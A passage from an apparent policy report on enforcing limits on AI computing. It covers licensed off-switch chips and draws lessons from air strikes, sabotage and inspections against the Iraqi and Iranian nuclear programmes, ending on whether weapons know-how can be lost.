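Another way to shorten a breakout is to build chips that stop working unless somebody keeps authorising them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design with thousands of small security circuits spread across each chip. Each circuit controls an essential function, such as addition or data routing, and has an allowance of operations that starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on.

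To get an allowance, the circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authoriser. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. The circuit checks the signature, adds to its allowance and then subtracts one for every operation it performs. When the allowance runs out, the function stops. Since each licence works for only one random number, the owner cannot use it twice.

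Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded building with no internet connection. A licensed chip stops working when its licence expires, so the authoriser doesn't have to find or contact it. Hesitation by other governments, which usually helps a violator, would instead let the violator's licences expire. Scher and colleagues suggest that several countries could share control of the licences, so that if one withdrew from the agreement, the others could disable its chips by refusing to renew their licences.

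This works only if the allowance is small. A week's allowance for 100,000 chips as fast as the H100 would permit 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Petrie's basic design also does not distinguish training from inference, although later versions might license only particular models or tasks. Until then, inspectors would have to check what people did with the chips.

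An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits on a chip without damaging the functions they control, and then do the same to thousands of other chips. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Petrie designed them mainly to resist a secret billion-dollar project, and treats a government that openly takes its chips apart as a more ambitious threat. Stealing the authoriser's keys would be easier than altering the chips, and would let the thief issue unlimited licences. Petrie would therefore require several independent parties to approve each licence, and would use different keys for different batches of chips. Destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable all the chips that depend on them. That would come close to burning them in a single act, but it would not stop anyone from making new chips.

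Introducing such chips would be slow, because hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and replacing the old chips would take even longer. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could add some controls to existing chips within one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. A country with its own chip factories could also leave out the security circuits, so inspectors would have to keep examining new chips for as long as anyone made them.

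## Iraq's nuclear programme: one air strike, then years of inspection

Nobody has yet policed AI chips for decades, so this section looks at Iraq's nuclear programme, on which outsiders tried both a single attack and lasting inspection while Saddam Hussein was in power. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor and left. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, United Nations inspectors spent more than seven years finding and dismantling what Iraq had built since the air strike.

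A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and engineers then separate it chemically from the used fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share to around 90% for a weapon. Enrichment doesn't need a reactor, so an attacker who destroys a reactor leaves the enrichment route open.

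### Whether the reactor could have made a bomb

Iraq signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to build nuclear weapons. It later asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead sold it Osirak, a research reactor that was much worse at making plutonium. As Bennett Ramberg explains in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, Iraq also had to accept French managers until 1989, cameras around the core and regular visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

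Israel lobbied France to cancel the sale, then sabotaged the reactor core in a French warehouse in 1979. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s dropped 16 bombs on the nearly finished reactor, according to The Japan Times' *An Israeli strike on Iran would backfire* (2012). Prime Minister Menachem Begin said publicly that Iraq would otherwise have had several nuclear bombs within four years.

Whether Begin was right depends partly on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. The political scientist Dan Reiter collected the estimates in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). The last column below assumes 5 kg of plutonium per bomb, which is enough only for the most sophisticated designs.

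| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| French officials | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli officials | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, 2004 | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

Reiter doubts that Iraq could have diverted this much plutonium without anyone noticing. Making enough for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool, in front of French technicians. It would also have required extra fuel, which France could refuse to supply. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued that Iraq could shut the inspectors out, as it did for a few months after an Iranian air raid in 1980. But some French technicians stayed at the site during those months, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

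FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* reports that Iraq admitted in 1991 that it had secretly separated about five grams of plutonium at the same complex, using material from an older Soviet reactor. That is a thousandth of the amount in the table, so it does little to weaken Reiter's case against large-scale diversion.

The reactor may have been more useful for training than for making a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed Iraqi scientists, argues in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that Iraq wanted the experience it would need to run a larger reactor without inspectors. If so, Iraq was still far from having a bomb when Israel destroyed the reactor it planned to learn from.

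### What Iraq did after the strike

Before June 1981, Iraq had no organisation, staff or budget dedicated to acquiring nuclear weapons. Braut-Hegghammer wrote in a 2010 article, quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome* (2011), that by September it had a secret programme with all three. Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from prison and eventually put him in charge of the programme.

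Reiter reports that the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The earlier figures presumably include civilian work, since Braut-Hegghammer found no weapons budget before the strike. All four figures seem to come from Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who defected. A former co-author accused him of exaggerating, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

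France declined to rebuild Osirak, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium. Its scientists tried several methods, including electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to pull apart beams of the two kinds of uranium, and centrifuges, which separate them by spinning uranium gas at high speed. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their factories, and to build them with walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the structure standing for quick repair. Iraq stayed in the treaty so that IAEA inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins, while the new work went on elsewhere.

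The larger programme was also badly run. Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016) describes scientists who spent their days in meetings blaming each other for delays, and who knew by 1987 that they would miss their 1990 deadline but were afraid to tell Saddam. The programme made better progress only after Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, took over and bought equipment from Germany and other countries. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected it to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994, and the former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that it would have enough for two by 1995.

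### The argument that the strike bought time

Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq never got a bomb. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was too difficult to finish before the 1991 war. Kenneth Pollack, formerly of the US National Security Council, thinks the delay was just long enough to stop Saddam from ever getting a bomb, because sanctions and inspections followed the war. Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* quotes former US president Bill Clinton calling the strike "a really good thing".

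The time Israel gained depends almost entirely on what would have happened without the strike. If Begin was right, Iraq would have had bombs between 1983 and 1985. After the strike, Iraq's enrichment programme would probably have produced one between 1993 and 1997, which makes the delay 8 to 14 years. If Reiter is right that inspections would have kept Osirak from producing a bomb, the strike gained no time and may have brought the bomb closer by causing Iraq to start its secret programme earlier.

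The disagreement is therefore largely about whether Saddam would have started such a programme anyway. From 1978 he told aides in private that Iraq needed nuclear weapons, and in 1979 he reportedly ordered his scientists to build one. But by June 1981 they had done little, and the war with Iran was draining the country's resources. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that losing Osirak and failing to replace it had compelled Iraq to pursue secret enrichment (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

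*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that the strike set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, while forcing Iraq onto a slower technical route. This seems the fairest reading, and it means that Pollack's argument depends on luck, because Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, before the enrichment plants were ready, and the Israelis could not have planned on that in 1981. Ford's thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2004) is more favourable to the strike but still describes it as a one-time benefit, because governments that fear another raid disperse and harden their facilities.

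### Sixteen attacks compared

The strike on Osirak is the best-known attack on a nuclear programme. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 16 such attacks from 1942 to 2007. They included any use of force by a state against facilities related to a nuclear weapons programme, if the attacker intended to delay the bomb. They measured success by how long an attack delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. That requires a judgement about when each country could have built one without the attack, as the dispute over Osirak shows.

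The peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less successful, because they often missed their targets or the attackers did not know where the important facilities were. These averages are a weak guide to any future attack, because there are only 16 cases and several are raids on the same unfinished Iranian reactor at Bushehr. Governments may also choose to attack the programmes that are the easiest targets.

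Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. In the simulation of attacks on AI computing, the longest delays also came from attacks so early that few governments would be willing to launch them.

The effect of an attack also depends on the target's ability to rebuild. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state with very little nuclear infrastructure may give up after an attack, while one that has mastered the whole process can rebuild and may become more determined. Ramberg makes the same distinction. Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor could end the programme because Syria had relied on North Korean engineering and couldn't replace the reactor on its own. Where a state can rebuild, he argues, attackers must either get inspectors in or prepare to strike again,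 as Israel and the United States later did in Iran.

### What the inspectors found and destroyed

The 1991 war tested bombing on a much larger scale. American planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the war began, and inspectors later found more than 20 nuclear sites. The coalition destroyed the installations it knew about, but *The Osirak Fallacy* (Betts, 2006) notes that Western intelligence had missed a huge part of the programme.

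The Security Council's ceasefire terms, Resolution 687 of April 1991, required Iraq to declare all its nuclear-weapons material and equipment and give them up. The IAEA handled nuclear disarmament, while a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. UNSCOM could also choose sites for the nuclear inspectors to visit. A near-total ban on Iraqi oil exports would stay in force until Iraq had disarmed.

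Iraq's first declaration left out every enrichment plant and the weapons laboratory at Al Atheer. Iraqi staff buried the magnetic separation equipment, then dug it up and drove it from site to site ahead of the inspectors. Guards once kept an inspection team waiting at the front gate of a military camp while a convoy left by the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and the guards fired warning shots. In September 1991, Iraqi officials seized a large collection of documents from the inspectors and kept most of it for about six hours while they removed the papers on weapon design. The papers they missed proved that Al Atheer existed to build bombs.

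The inspectors had finished most of the destruction by November 1992. They blew up buildings with more than 50,000 square metres of floor space, and destroyed or disabled over 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tons of special alloys. By February 1994 they had removed all of Iraq's known weapons-usable nuclear material. The United States backed the inspectors with force, firing cruise missiles in January 1993 at a factory that had made parts for the enrichment programme.

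Even so, Iraq was still keeping secrets after more than four years of inspections. In August 1995, Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan, and Iraq then handed over much more information about its centrifuges and weapon design.

Monitoring followed the demolition and was fully running by August 1994. Inspectors arrived at sites unannounced, interviewed staff, tested air and water for traces of nuclear work and studied overhead photographs. The IAEA reported to the United Nations (1997) that they had carried out more than 40 joint inspections of sites capable of banned work between 1996 and October 1997 and found no sign of such work. Demetrius Perricos, a senior UN weapons inspector, expected monitoring to last for years. "You couldn't have disarmament and stop monitoring afterward," he said in the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons*.

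Monitoring had to continue because the scientists were still in Iraq. FAS warned in 1998 that Iraq lacked only the nuclear material for a bomb, and that under some scenarios it might build one before inspectors noticed. In *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Fisher reports a proposal to require Iraq to let several dozen key scientists and their families move abroad before sanctions ended.

### Four years without inspectors

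Saddam had cooperated, grudgingly, to get the sanctions lifted. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), he believed by 1998 that he had met the UN's demands, yet the sanctions remained. American officials had suggested that they would oppose lifting them while he held power, which gave him little reason to keep cooperating. Iraq restricted the inspectors' work in August and stopped cooperating with UNSCOM altogether at the end of October. In December the UN withdrew its inspectors, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Saddam did not let inspectors back in until November 2002.

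This gap of almost four years is the best evidence of how long the earlier work would last without inspectors in the country. Iraq sped up its missile development, and some new designs exceeded the UN's range limit, but it did not restart its nuclear programme. Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group, told the US Congress in 2004 that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that his team had found no evidence of a revival, RFE/RL reported. His group included more than 1,200 specialists with free access to the occupied country. They found that Iraq's banned weapons programmes had decayed almost completely, according to the Acronym Institute's summary of Duelfer's *Comprehensive Report* (2004).

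After the inspectors left, sanctions still limited what Iraq could import, and American and British aircraft still patrolled much of the country. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam avoided starting any banned programme because he would lose his chance of ending the sanctions if it were discovered. He meant to rebuild once they ended, although the group found no written plan. By the end of 1999 the sanctions were close to collapse, because neighbouring countries were helping Iraq to smuggle goods and the Security Council was divided. Iraq went 12 years without rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the 2003 invasion makes it impossible to say how much longer that would have lasted.

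### The costs, and the mistake of 2003

The restraints were expensive, above all for ordinary Iraqis. The Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1997) calculated that Iraq had already given up more than $100 billion in oil revenue, ten times what Hamza said the nuclear programme cost, while its infrastructure fell apart. From 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil to buy food and other civilian goods. The government raised about $11 billion outside UN control through kickbacks on those sales, smuggling and trade agreements with other governments, so the regime recovered while some of the hardship continued.

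Not knowing that the restraints had worked also did harm. The Carnegie Endowment records that, in an October 2002 estimate, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme after the inspectors left. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a full programme. UN inspectors who returned that November reported no evidence of one either. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, partly to remove weapons that did not exist, and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence that followed.

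Saddam shares responsibility for the mistake. He deliberately left doubt about his weapons to deter Iran, and Iraq had concealed so much in the early 1990s that a lack of evidence reassured few people. The IAEA had warned that finding no sign of banned work did not prove there was none. The inspections of the 1990s had stopped Iraq from rebuilding its nuclear programme, but after they ended, other governments had no reliable way to tell whether it had since done so.

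### Why the comparison is uneven

Judged by results alone, inspection did far better than the air strike. Iraq began a larger programme within three months of losing Osirak, but did not rebuild in the 12 years after the Gulf War. The circumstances were very different, though. In 1981, Israel acted alone, was almost universally condemned, and could not control what Iraq did next. In 1991, Iraq had just lost a war against a broad coalition, the Security Council had agreed on the ceasefire terms, and the United States could bomb the country again if Iraq refused to comply. The defeat and the embargo therefore account for some of the later success.

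Inspection without that pressure had already failed. Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors in Iraq normally saw only the sites Iraq declared, and they missed a secret programme that may have employed thousands of people. After 1991 they could go wherever they or UNSCOM chose, and Iraq faced consequences for turning them away. The United States and China would be much harder to coerce than a defeated Iraq, and under the draft AI agreement either could block an inspection of its territory.

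## Iran's nuclear programme: repeated sabotage and attack

Unlike Iraq, which lost its war before its enrichment plants were ready, Iran had time to build a whole industry. It could make centrifuges by the thousand, so it was likely to replace any that were destroyed. Since about 2009, other governments have tried a computer worm, a negotiated agreement, explosions, assassinations and two bombing campaigns. Iran denies seeking a bomb. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe it stopped developing a warhead in 2003, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, though Israel and some experts think it secretly kept parts of that work.

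### The computer worm

In June 2010, security researchers found Stuxnet, a worm that changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, until some of them broke. The operators saw normal readings while this happened. The *New York Times* later described it as a joint American and Israeli operation, which neither government has acknowledged.

David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated from IAEA records that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. The *Washington Post* reported that, over about six months, the agency's cameras had recorded workers carrying out broken machines and bringing in new ones almost as fast.

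Analysts disagree about how much time Iran lost. In the IAEA's quarterly counts, the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell by 23%, from 4,920 in May 2009 to 3,772 in January 2010, and did not pass its old level until February 2011. That 21-month gap falls within the delay of 18 months to two years that Obama administration officials estimated. But the plant produced more enriched uranium per month in 2010 than in 2009, because the remaining machines worked better. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka argued that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the supposed attack, and that Iran may have benefited from learning where it was vulnerable.

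Some of the centrifuges might have failed anyway, since the design was old and unreliable. Stuxnet probably held back the plant's growth for about a year without reducing its output. By late 2013, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, twice as many as before the worm.

### An agreement that gave a year's warning

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its programme in return for relief from sanctions. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and gave up 98% of its enriched uranium. For 15 years it could keep only 300 kg, enriched to at most 3.67%, and could not enrich any at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain.

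American officials judged the agreement by how long Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. They estimated that the agreement lengthened this time from two to three months to at least twelve. Iran would enrich uranium more slowly with fewer centrifuges, and without its stockpile it would have to start almost from natural uranium.

Other governments could use that year only if they knew when it had started, so inspectors were allowed to visit Natanz daily and monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran could delay their access to a suspected secret site by at most 24 days. The IAEA expected the extra monitoring to cost about €9 million a year, far less than a war would cost.

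Critics objected that the limits would expire. President Obama conceded in 2015 that Iran's breakout time would shrink almost to zero after about 13 years. Andrea Stricker and Mark Dubowitz of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which opposed the agreement, stress in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* that the centrifuge programme survived this period of diplomacy. In 2018, Israeli agents stole an archive from Tehran which showed that Iran had kept its old research on bomb design.

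These are good reasons to doubt that the agreement could have lasted for decades, but it failed much earlier for a different reason. In May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran observed the limits for another year and then broke them one after another. By July 2024, the US secretary of state estimated that Iran could make the uranium for a bomb in one or two weeks.

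### Sabotage and fewer inspections

Sabotage resumed as the agreement collapsed, and most observers attribute it to Israel. In July 2020, an explosion wrecked a hall at Natanz where workers assembled centrifuges. That November, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons research. An explosion cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, and in June a drone hit a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts.

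Each attack did damage, but Iran often responded by expanding enrichment or restricting inspections. Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring both. Iran ended the extra inspections in February 2021 and began enriching uranium to 60% within a week of the April explosion. The drone attack destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras at Karaj and badly damaged another. Iran then took all four down and agreed only in December to let the agency replace them.

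Iran might have done much of this anyway to put pressure on the United States over sanctions. Whatever its reasons, from 2021 the IAEA could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making, so when the bombing began in 2025, nobody outside Iran had a reliable count of them.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined it on 22 June. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reported that American aircraft dropped 14 of their largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz. The Irish Times' *Some of Iran’s enriched uranium survived attacks, Israeli official says* (2025) reported broad agreement that the strikes had damaged or destroyed all of the roughly 18,000 working centrifuges at the two plants. The Institute for Science and International Security counted nearly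 22,000 at three sites, including machines that were not running, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). By comparison, the earlier Stuxnet attack had broken about 1,000 centrifuges.

Israel also attacked Iran's ability to recover. In Axios' *Israeli officials see "significant" damage to Iran's nuclear facilities* (2025), officials said Israel had destroyed several centrifuge production lines and killed dozens of leading nuclear scientists.

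President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Within days, officials leaked an assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that the strikes had set it back by "a few months", which a US official confirmed for MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025). The agency had low confidence in this assessment, according to CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission estimated a setback of many years, provided that Iran "does not get access to nuclear material", as quoted in CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*.

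| Who made the estimate | What they estimated | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | Setback to the programme | A few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, June 2025 | Time until some centrifuges could run again | Months |
| Pentagon spokesman, July 2025 | Setback to the programme | One to two years |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | Setback to Iran's ability to develop a bomb | Many years |
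| US intelligence agencies, after the strikes | Time needed to build one bomb | Nine months to a year, up from three to six months |

These people were partly estimating different things. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* points out that building a single bomb would take less time than rebuilding the whole programme. The last row is the most useful because the same agencies estimated the time to a bomb before and after the attack. By their figures, the heaviest attack on a nuclear programme up to then added about six months to that time.

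### The uranium that survived

The gain was small largely because Iran probably still had its uranium. Before the strikes it held about 440 kg enriched to 60%, which the IAEA considers enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Enriching natural uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so Iran could do the rest with a small fraction of the centrifuges it lost. Bombs can bury the material but not destroy it, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, June 27, 2025* (2025).

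The IAEA believes that about half of Iran's highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, but has been unable to check. The Miami Herald reports that American officials considered sending ground troops to seize it.

The uranium poses the same difficulty as the weights of a trained AI model, because it is easy to hide and outlasts the plant that made it. But nobody can copy uranium, and Iran has only 440 kg of it, so somebody could in principle take it all away.

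### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Israel hit several nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant, while American forces concentrated on Iran's leadership, weapons and arms industry. After two months of war, US intelligence agencies still thought Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. Eric Brewer, a former senior US intelligence analyst, was not surprised, because the American strikes had not put nuclear targets first and the uranium was probably too deep for American bombs. Some analysts also thought the 2025 strikes had left few major nuclear targets that aircraft could destroy easily and safely.

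Albright takes a more favourable view of the attacks. His institute concluded in May that wrecking laboratories and killing specialists had badly damaged Iran's work on turning uranium into a weapon (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). In June he called the campaign "very successful" in technical terms (Iran International, 2026, *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war*). He may well be right that Iran would now find it harder to build a working bomb. The official estimate could fail to reflect this, because counting centrifuges is much easier than judging how well the surviving scientists would do.

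The unchanged estimate can also support the attackers' case. It measures how long Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to, and it was the same in May 2026 as the previous summer. As far as American analysts could tell, Iran had not moved any closer to a bomb in most of a year. That could mean that the threat of another attack was working, or that Iran had not tried.

### What Iran could rebuild

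Recent assessments agree that Iran can recover, but few say how fast. In November 2026, Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear expert, said in an interview that the strikes had caused a significant delay but that Iran still had the resources to rebuild (Cohen, 2026, *The threat from Isfahan*). Azodi (2026), in *Dismantle, weaponize, or rebuild*, thinks the attacks severely reduced Iran's enrichment capacity without removing its expertise, its industry or its reasons for having a programme. Azodi expects Iran to restore the ability to make a bomb but not to make one.

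How quickly Iran could replace its centrifuges depends heavily on Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. Iran said in 2020 that the complex would hold a factory able to make several thousand centrifuges a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. At 4,000 a year, replacing 18,000 machines would take four and a half years, or less if newer models each did more work. Iran would need far fewer to further enrich its remaining 60% enriched uranium.

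Iran may not have to wait for the factory either. Israeli intelligence believes that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain after the June 2025 war (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026, *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain*). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* dates the move to that autumn. If this is right, many centrifuges survived a campaign that supposedly destroyed every installed one. Nobody outside Iran can confirm the move, because the IAEA has never had access to the site.

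### What outsiders no longer know

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

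By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the bombing had missed, the IAEA (2025) told its board. When the second war began, the agency had to stop all its fieldwork in Iran. It resumed in June 2026 with one visit to the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power station, which was still the only place it inspected in the quarter before its November meeting (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

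After a long absence, inspectors cannot easily account for all of a country's uranium again. They track it through an unbroken series of measurements, seals and camera recordings, which the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had lost this continuity for the material at all the bombed sites. If Iran let inspectors in tomorrow and showed them 400 kg, they would have to work out whether the other 40 kg, about enough for one bomb, was under rubble or in a secret plant.

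The attacks have also given Iran reasons to keep inspectors out. It cites security concerns and an American reward for information about its nuclear work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Grossi says that Iran now makes the inspectors' return depend on a wider deal (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026)). Iran can now use uncertainty about the uranium in bargaining. *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (Zamirirad, 2026) describes a shift from calculated latency, in which Iran openly stayed close to a bomb, to calculated ambiguity.

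Spies and satellites can provide some of the information that inspectors used to collect. Israel's intelligence on Iran has been very good, judging by the number of scientists it found and killed. But other governments cannot check a secret report that centrifuges are inside a mountain. The false belief that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme also arose after inspectors had left.

### Deeper sites and methods that stop working

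Stuxnet depended on secrecy. Once researchers published how it worked, Iran could remove it from its computers and look for anything similar. Later saboteurs used explosives and drones, which were obvious attacks, and Iran adapted to those as well. Pickaxe Mountain was originally a replacement for the assembly hall that saboteurs wrecked in 2020, and the new factory is much harder to destroy.

The largest American bombs may also be becoming less useful. The halls at Pickaxe Mountain are up to 100 metres down in granite, and analysts quoted by Cook doubt that the bombs used at Fordow could destroy them. In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, Bermudez (2026) found more building work there in 2026 than in any earlier year. The United States is developing new ways to attack the site, according to CNN, as cited in Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction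 at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026).

Attackers can adapt too, and some of the damage they do makes the next attack easier. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that Iran is less able to protect a rush to build a bomb now that the United States has destroyed so many of its air defences. Iran therefore has to put its most valuable work deep underground, which is slow and expensive. But the attackers have to invent a new weapon whenever Iran digs deeper, and they may not have one ready in time.

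### Whether repeated attack can be enforcement

It may not matter that each attack gains only months if the attackers can always come back. Iran still had no nuclear weapon in late 2026, 16 years after researchers found Stuxnet, and no one has reported it resuming uranium enrichment. In July 2025, an Israeli official warned that any attempt to dig up the uranium would bring more bombing, according to The Irish Times. In the simulation of attacks on AI computing, continued destruction also caused far longer delays than a single strike.

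To keep Iran from building a bomb, the attackers have to succeed every time. Suppose Iran restarted immediately after each attack and always needed nine months to a year to build a bomb. Over 20 years, the attackers would have to find and stop it 20 to 27 times. If they had a 95% chance of success each time, independently of the others, their chance of succeeding every time would be 25% to 36%. With a 99% chance each time, it would be 76% to 82%. Iran has been much less eager to restart, so these figures exaggerate the danger in this case, but they show how reliable an enforcer would have to be against a determined opponent.

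Attackers also need to know what a site is for before they bomb it. In December 2025, Iran began visible building work near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, and by the following April a tunnel was taking shape. An analyst told Cook that the site could be a missile base, while the Institute for Science and International Security said that nobody could rule out a nuclear purpose. A government that relies on force must decide whether to attack such sites on weak evidence. It may be too late to act if the government waits for better evidence, but bombing every suspicious tunnel would keep it at war almost permanently.

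The 2026 war shows how damaging that can be. Iran choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil, and caused a global energy crisis. A preliminary peace deal was in place by mid-June, according to *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026), but by July the two sides were exchanging deadly attacks again. American intelligence analysts expected the strikes to do little to soften Iran's position and saw the two countries as stuck between peace and war indefinitely (*US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). By August, the war was using up American weapons and political support, according to *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026).

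Repeated attack has therefore worked as enforcement so far, against a country with weak air defences and no nuclear weapons. To keep it working, the United States and Israel would need accurate intelligence without inspectors, weapons that can reach deeper and deeper sites, and voters who will accept another war whenever Iran starts to rebuild. The 2015 agreement also depended on political support, and lost it in less than three years. While it lasted, inspectors knew where Iran's declared uranium was, and other countries would have had about a year to act if Iran had tried to make a bomb. In late November 2026 the whereabouts of the uranium were still unknown, and President Trump said that the United States would "definitely hit Pickaxe Mountain" if it attacked again.

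## Whether know-how can be lost

Iraq and Iran lost much of their nuclear equipment to bombs and inspectors but kept much of their expertise. Expertise disappears only if people die, forget it or fail to pass it on.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the know-how for building nuclear weapons could be lost. Their article *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) later became a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They argued that textbooks hold only explicit knowledge, in response to the common assumption that the bomb can't be uninvented because its physics is in textbooks. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy. If building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, and everyone stops building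 bombs for long enough, later engineers would have to reinvent part of the work.

### The evidence from bomb programmes

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, a physicist could already explain the basic idea of the bomb to recruits in five lectures. The future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought assembling a bomb would be easy once somebody had made the plutonium. An early plan provided for 43 people, but less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Some purified plutonium, which the plan had not included, but many worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

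MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who by the late 1980s were using computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers still considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield was within 25% of it, and they relied on judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust. One had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design and found it impossible. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and one interviewee thought the country had only about fifty good ones. The training time has hardly changed. A physicist quoted in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) puts it at five to ten years.

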